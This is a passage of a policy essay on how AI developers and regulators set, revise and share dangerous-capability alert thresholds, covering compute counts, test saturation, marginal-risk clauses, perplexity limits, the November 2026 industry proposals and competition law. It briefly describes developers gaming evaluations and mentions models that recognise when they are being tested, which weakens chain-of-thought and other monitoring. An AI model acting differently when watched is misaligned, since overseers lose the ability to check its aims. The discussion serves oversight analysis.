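Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. For this threshold they count new models each year, while for the fixed thresholds they give running totals. Subtracting each year's median total from the next year's makes the two roughly comparable.

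| Year | New models above $10^{25}$ operations | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 22 | 14 |
| 2026 | about 32 | 15 |
| 2027 | about 40 | 16 |
| 2028 | about 48 | 15 |

The moving threshold keeps the workload steady, though the estimate ranges widely, from 6 to 35 models a year. Under the fixed threshold, the workload more than doubles in three years. Kumar and Manning point out that the choice depends on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute level of capability or from its lead over other models. For help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, the absolute level seems to matter more.

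A moving compute threshold also lets through more capable models every year. The largest training runs grow by a factor of four to five annually, and the threshold rises with them. Meanwhile, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of about six each year. If both trends continue, matching a model just below next year's threshold using this year's methods would take roughly 24 to 30 times as much compute as training a model just below the current one.

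Other counts broadly agree with the forecast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above $10^{26}$ operations by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's median of 24 for the end of 2026, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI also expected 11 models near the largest training run in 2030, with a plausible range of 3 to 56.

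Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries at the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, and another 22 models might belong there. Epoch AI had to infer the compute for about half of the 33 from indirect evidence such as benchmark scores and the developer's resources. All these counts leave out most smaller models and treat a base model and its later versions as one, so a regulator who had to assess each version separately would have more assessments to do than there are models in these counts.

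Developers and regulators could use both kinds of threshold. They would use a fixed threshold, based on harm, to decide which models need any assessment, and a moving one to decide which to assess first when experts are short of time. This would keep the workload manageable without declaring a model safe just because others are more capable.

### When tests run out of difficult tasks

A test can show growth only as long as it contains tasks that the best models fail. Most tasks in METR's original set took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). If time horizons double every four months, a test's designers need tasks eight times as long to keep it useful for another year. If the doubling time is 2.9 months, they need tasks about 18 times as long.

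AISI has nearly run out of cyber tasks that models can't reliably solve. The longest takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted its limit on how much text a model could process. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. It keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, although this understates what they can do.

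Saturation affects all three approaches. A developer that compares its new model with its last one sees a gain from 97% to 99% and concludes that progress has slowed. In a pool with an average of 96% and a standard deviation of 3 points, an alert set two standard deviations above the average would require a score of 102%. If the critical level lies beyond the hardest task, the test cannot show how close a model is to it.

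METR's time-horizon test has this last problem. Its measurements become unreliable at 16 hours, which is below both the illustrative critical level of 40 hours and the 22-hour alert level for a doubling time of seven months. The alert levels for doubling times of four months or less are within range. Faster progress requires a lower alert level, which is easier to measure, but the developer still needs another test to find out whether a model has reached the critical level.

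Longer tasks also add uncertainty. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in METR's January set, and METR estimated how long a person would need for the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's newest tests of public models. These include much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reports. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks will take longer to saturate, but they need human graders, so a developer can't run them every week.

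Developers should stop relying on a test before models reach its maximum score. A developer could decide in advance to treat any score above 90% as an alert, whatever the baseline predicts, because scores that high can't rule out a large jump in capability. It also needs a harder test ready by then, as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3 Pro.

Outside testers can't cover every model. METR has limited staff and skips some releases, so its tracker still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5 after its update of May 8, 2026. A pooled baseline that depends on one tester will be missing more models as the number of models grows.

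### Newcomers and open-weight models

For a company without a record, partial pooling takes the expected growth rate from the industry, but that rate may be too low. A company that is catching up can use others' published methods and may improve faster than the leaders until it reaches them. Until a company has its own record, it should allow for a larger error and use a lower alert level than an established company with the same test score.

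Kumar and Manning expected more companies to train models at the largest scale, so this problem will probably become more common. An absolute threshold handles it best because it applies to a developer's first model as easily as to later ones.

Rules that compare each model with the leader can miss open-weight models, however capable they become. Suppose the best open-weight models are six months behind the best closed models, and time horizons double every four months. The best open-weight model would then always have about 35% of the leader's time horizon. A rule that flags any model with at least half the leader's time horizon would never flag it, even when its time horizon reached 40 hours, because the leader's would by then be about 113 hours.

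With a fixed threshold, the same delay provides useful warning. If the leading closed model sets off an alert at 14 hours, it is about six months from the critical level, and open-weight models are about a year from it. Governments and companies that protect networks or screen DNA orders would have that year to prepare, if the closed model's developer tells them about the alert. This is one of the better arguments for a common scale.

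Tse and colleagues called for a lower alert threshold for open-weight models, and the buffer formula also shows how much lower it might have to be. If fine-tuning and better tools could double the model's time horizon after release, the alert level in the example would fall from 14 hours to 7.

### A formal model of falling behind

Tests have to improve along with AI systems, and *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show what happens when they don't. The model places every danger on a single scale, and each test can detect a certain level of danger. An AI system's estimated danger is the highest level that any test detects. In the model, tests can miss a danger but can't give a false alarm, so the estimate never exceeds the true level.

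How well the tests work at danger level $u$ depends on a detection rate $r(u)$. If the threshold is $y^*$ and the system's true level is $y$, the probability that the tests have missed the crossing is

$$P(\text{missed}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right)$$

Every good test between the threshold and the system's true level lowers the chance of missing that the system has crossed the threshold. Tests below the threshold don't help, because a system can pass them without having crossed it.

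On a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5 and a detection rate of 0.5 throughout, a system at level 10 has an 8% chance of having crossed the threshold undetected. If the developer runs out of good tests at level 6 and the rate falls to 0.1 from there on, the chance rises to 41%. Quadrupling the rate below level 6 lowers the chance to 9%. But when Bova and colleagues moved the threshold into the region with few tests, the chance of a miss exceeded 80% even with the higher rate below level 6.

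This is the mathematical counterpart of saturation. An alert threshold at the top of a test's range is of little use, because the developer also needs tests that work just above the threshold.

Bova and colleagues then asked how a developer with a limited testing budget should divide it. If the developer tests only for dangers close to what current models can do, its estimates fall further and further behind the truth. If it tests only for one distant threshold, it may miss the trend towards that threshold and cut spending on tests because nothing seems to be happening. They recommend dividing the budget between both kinds of test and spending it steadily.

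They also warn against relying on past estimates of danger to predict the next ones. If danger starts to rise faster, a forecast based on the old trend will be slow to reflect the change, even if it has been accurate until then. Both baselines have this weakness because they use earlier results to predict later ones.

Competition makes matters worse in the simulations. Companies invest in tests early on, and the estimates are good for a while. Then, as the pressure to release models grows, companies spend less on new tests, and the estimates abruptly fall behind just after people have learned to trust them.

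The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, because Bova and colleagues could not work out real detection rates from published evaluations, and real dangers don't lie on a single scale. Their warning about delay depends less on the exact numbers. A developer that starts building good tests late has less time to finish them and must spend more to get the same chance of detecting a danger. It also knows less about how fast the danger has been growing, so it is less likely to build the right tests.

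## Who sets the threshold and who may change it

A company saves money by delaying work on better tests, and it usually decides when that work begins. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each choose the test, set the score that triggers an alert and decide when to revise it, even though an alert would burden them. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed firmly rejected the idea that companies alone should set thresholds. With a common threshold, no single company makes all these choices, but the companies have to agree on a level, and each has a reason to prefer one that suits it.

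### The developer as its own examiner

A company can bias a result without anyone lying, by choosing a scoring method after seeing the results. Suppose Alder could score its new model in five defensible ways, which differ in prompts, time limits or rules on partial credit. The results vary independently around the model's true ability of 80, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the alert threshold is 75. If Alder picks its method before the test, there is a 16% chance that the model scores below 75 and doesn't trigger the alert. If Alder looks at all five results and reports the lowest, the chance rises to 58%.

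Choosing the method in advance removes most of this problem, which is why McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report whether they chose the decisive scores before testing. But a developer may still be able to change the threshold afterwards, even if it can't change its method.

If a model sets off an alert but the risk remains acceptable and the critical level is still far away, Google says its response plan "may include updating the alert threshold to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate". This is reasonable when the old threshold was too low, but the same people decide both whether the model is far from dangerous and whether to change the threshold.

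The buffer formula provides a partial check on changes to the threshold. Birch set its alert at 75 because the critical score was 90, it expected a gain of 12 points before the next test, and it allowed 3 points for error. If a model scores 76 and Birch then raises the alert to 80, the buffer shrinks to 10 points, less than the 12-point gain it expects. To justify the change, Birch would have to explain which of the three numbers had changed and why. Finding that the model was harmless would not be enough, because an alert is supposed to go off before a model becomes dangerous.

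Companies revise their safeguards as well as their alerts. *ryan greenblatt's shortform* criticises Anthropic for weakening a security requirement so that it no longer covered theft by employees. Anthropic argued that theft contributes little to the risk of amateurs making weapons with the model's help. Greenblatt replied that someone might steal a valuable model for other reasons, and that it could then spread widely and become more dangerous as people learned to get more out of it. He added that employees may find it harder to judge whether the company meets a standard that excludes theft by employees, and so harder to complain if the company falls short.

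### Google DeepMind's revised biological alert

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off Google DeepMind's alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At first the company could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level, but after further analysis it concluded that the model had not. Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025. Two months later, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did not meet the alert threshold under the revised framework.

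The company said it made the change because the new framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The company had focused on what a model could do in isolation, and now tried to estimate how much additional harm people could do with the model.

Some of the evidence supports this. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 3 Pro's answers were generally accurate but added little to what was already on the web, and they lacked the detail that attackers with modest resources would need. Experts who tried to get help from the model with specific attack scenarios found that it mostly saved time. The company also considered early results from a randomised laboratory trial that gave novices access to models including an older Gemini model. The trial by Hong and colleagues is another reason not to rely on written tests alone.

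A sceptic would point out that the newer model hadn't become worse at biology. It improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and did notably better than Deep Think on the part about cloning DNA. Its score on a test of virology troubleshooting did not change significantly. So the alert stopped because the company had changed how it judged the danger, which it had an interest in doing.

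The two verdicts aren't enough to settle the matter, because both the model and the rule differ between them. It would be fairer to apply both versions of the threshold to both models. If Deep Think also fell below the new threshold, that would suggest the old one was too sensitive or the new one is too lax, and outsiders could then argue about the evidence on harm.

I find the company's explanation plausible. The cyber alert stayed on under the same revision, so Google DeepMind didn't loosen everything. It also kept its safeguards against weapons misuse in place for Gemini 3 Pro. But the case shows that outsiders have to take a lot on trust when a company revises its own alert.

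### When a rival's release changes the requirements

Some companies also have clauses, based on the idea of marginal risk, that let them do less if a competitor has already released a similar model.

In Google's framework, the clause applies once a model has reached a critical or tracked level for misuse. Google then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, partly by looking at other public models. Google says that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". A rival's release therefore does not cancel Google's alert, but it can reduce the safeguards Google considers necessary before release.

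Google's list of considerations for judging safeguards on models that could automate AI research leaves out what rivals have released. But in every field, its security rules allow Google to consider its protection against theft adequate if it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly announce the adjustment and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI is now revising the framework and may not keep the clause.

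The argument for such clauses is that one company's caution achieves little when attackers can turn to another. Google says some safeguards are much less valuable to society if only part of the industry adopts them. A company that withholds a model when an equally capable one is already available to everybody gives up the model's benefits and its own customers for almost no gain in safety. It may also lose influence it could use to raise standards later.

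The main objection is that the least careful company ends up setting the standard for everyone else. Looking at each company's marginal risk can also understate the harm their models cause together. Suppose there would be 1 serious attack a year without any capable model, 5 if either Alder or Birch released one without safeguards, and 5.5 if both did. Once both models are out, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would prevent only half an attack a year, even though the two models together cause 4.5. Each company's marginal risk is low only because the other's model is available, so neither has a reason to act first.

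OpenAI must announce an adjustment, which helps somewhat because regulators can then see which release started the decline. A stricter clause could make the adjustment temporary, or require the company to restore its safeguards when the rival improves its own. Neither remedy works for an open-weight model, because its developer can't withdraw it.

### Gaming a common threshold

A common threshold that stayed fixed when a rival carelessly released a model would avoid this race to the bottom. But it would also give every company a reason to make its models look less capable on the shared measure.

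A developer could get around a limit based on perplexity. Lower perplexity is better, so a model that scored 0.69 would be too capable under a limit of 0.70. If its developer replaced a tenth of the test tokens with text on which the model scores 1.0, the average would rise to about 0.72, putting the model back within the limit. A developer could also put more of its computing power into later training, which perplexity doesn't measure.

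Companies would also bargain over the limit. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, while an OpenAI model has scored about 0.76. A limit of 0.75 would restrain OpenAI almost immediately but leave Microsoft room to catch up. A limit of 0.65 would restrain neither for a while. Companies near the front would probably argue for a limit just beyond their next model, while those behind would probably argue for one that keeps the leaders from advancing.

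Companies also have a reason to withhold the data a pooled baseline needs, because publishing results helps their rivals. OpenAI acknowledged that its perplexity figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. If only the companies with the least to hide contribute, the pooled baseline will not represent the whole industry.

### The proposals of November 2026

In his essay of November 22, Jakub Pachocki proposed a shared measure. He also wants the industry to name a first limit on development together with the concrete achievement that would allow developers to go beyond it, however long that achievement takes. His example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects current methods of checking a model's aims to get worse as models improve, partly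 because models will more often recognise that they are being tested.

He considers this urgent because AI might produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not enough to keep pace.

On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made this the company's position. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each capability threshold. The main condition for passing the first would be that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity "used alongside other evaluations".

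Altman and Brockman also gave a commercial reason for shared rules, which would keep a cautious company from losing ground to a reckless one. In September OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. It said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Marginal-risk clauses address the same problem by excusing the company from the higher standard, while the proposal tries to hold its rivals to that standard.

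Neither text gives a number for the first limit. Pachocki wants agreed evaluations for the window of 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't propose that window as the limit. OpenAI also didn't name anyone who would check a company's measurements or act if the company exceeded the limit. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

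Reactions to Pachocki's essay were mostly friendly. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, called perplexity a natural measure to track and to build limits around, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman committed his company to reporting its pretraining progress on a common test set. These responses support openness, but none of them commits a company to stop at a given level.

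According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests, but he complains that it has not named a specific one. Its version of Epoch AI's capability index would be an obvious candidate, although it rests mostly on internal benchmarks. The company may also have said little because it had just gone public, and until December 14 securities rules made it risky to publish figures missing from its prospectus.

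Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own proposal on the same day as Altman and Brockman. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for legislation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains that under the fifth, regulators could block the training or release of a model above certain capability thresholds if it lacked matching safeguards. Another principle would impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to keep a model from developing its own successor without human involvement. Amodei would thus give a regulator the final decision, whereas OpenAI's text concerns standards that developers set together.

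In September, he had proposed a way to verify compliance in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. They could see whether a company had changed its test or kept a strong model out of the results, which someone reading a finished report could not. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this, but thezvi finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

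Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, argues that the slowdown Amodei proposes is not enough. He has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A permanent ban would still require someone to choose a threshold for "too powerful".

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on the next one. It can end both measures at any time. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

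In early December, thezvi still described Amodei's principles and OpenAI's measure as proposals and did not include an agreement on a common limit among the week's main developments.

### Competition law

Even companies that wanted such an agreement might hesitate to sign it. US competition law, particularly the Sherman Act, forbids rivals to agree to restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint commitment to slow development could count as a restriction on output or innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research would only partly protect the companies. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that in September Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits.

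Officials were not keen on an antitrust exemption for cooperation on AI safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning an effort to keep new competitors out (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate such cooperation and offered to meet any company with a concrete concern. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

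The antitrust risk of a common alert threshold depends largely on what the companies agree to do. In 2014 the two US competition agencies stated that rivals could generally share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns, as long as they did not share prices, output or business plans. Sharing test methods and results for dangerous capabilities looks fairly similar, but agreeing to stop training at a certain level does not. According to Mondaq's analysis, the 2014 statement may not cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. A common threshold that only triggers more testing should therefore be much easier to defend than a common limit on training, though it could still raise antitrust concerns if companies used it to coordinate their release dates.

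Specialists disagree about the limits. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, believes that agreements to prevent a catastrophe are lawful and increase output and competition. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down when they could have proposed joint safety protocols, with slower releases only as a consequence.

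The same article describes a European case in which carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions but agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI developers might face the same charge if they agreed on a common threshold and promised one another not to use a stricter one. A legally safer agreement would set a minimum and leave every company free to raise the alert earlier.

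### What the law requires

Laws already require large developers to have thresholds, but mostly let the developers choose them. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it must define measurable risk tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. This margin is close to the safety buffer described here, but the Code does not set its size.

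The Code also allows lighter treatment of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process. The new model must not score higher than this reference model on relevant benchmarks, beyond a negligible margin of error, and the developer must know the reference model well. Developers are presumed to know their own models well, so in practice the rule favours comparison with a developer's earlier releases over rivals' models. The choice of reference model matters because a developer whose new model qualifies does not have to use outside evaluators.

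California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawfare notes that the provisions of both laws depend on a developer having annual revenue of at least $500 million. This exempts small companies, but a new company's first model could be close to the best in the world before the company earns that much.

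California's law also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public then at least learns that a threshold has moved, though a justification of a sentence or two, like Google DeepMind's on its biological alert, might well be enough to comply.

Mowshowitz doubts that disclosure duties can restrain a company that wants to get around them. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 in addition to the policy it follows for its own purposes, and he expects any developer could meet a requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously. He supports Amodei's call for independent audits of those reports, but asks who would do them and who would decide whether a report is good enough. Amodei's proposed power to block a model would give the audits more force, but Congress has not enacted it, and the regulator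 would still need a threshold to apply.
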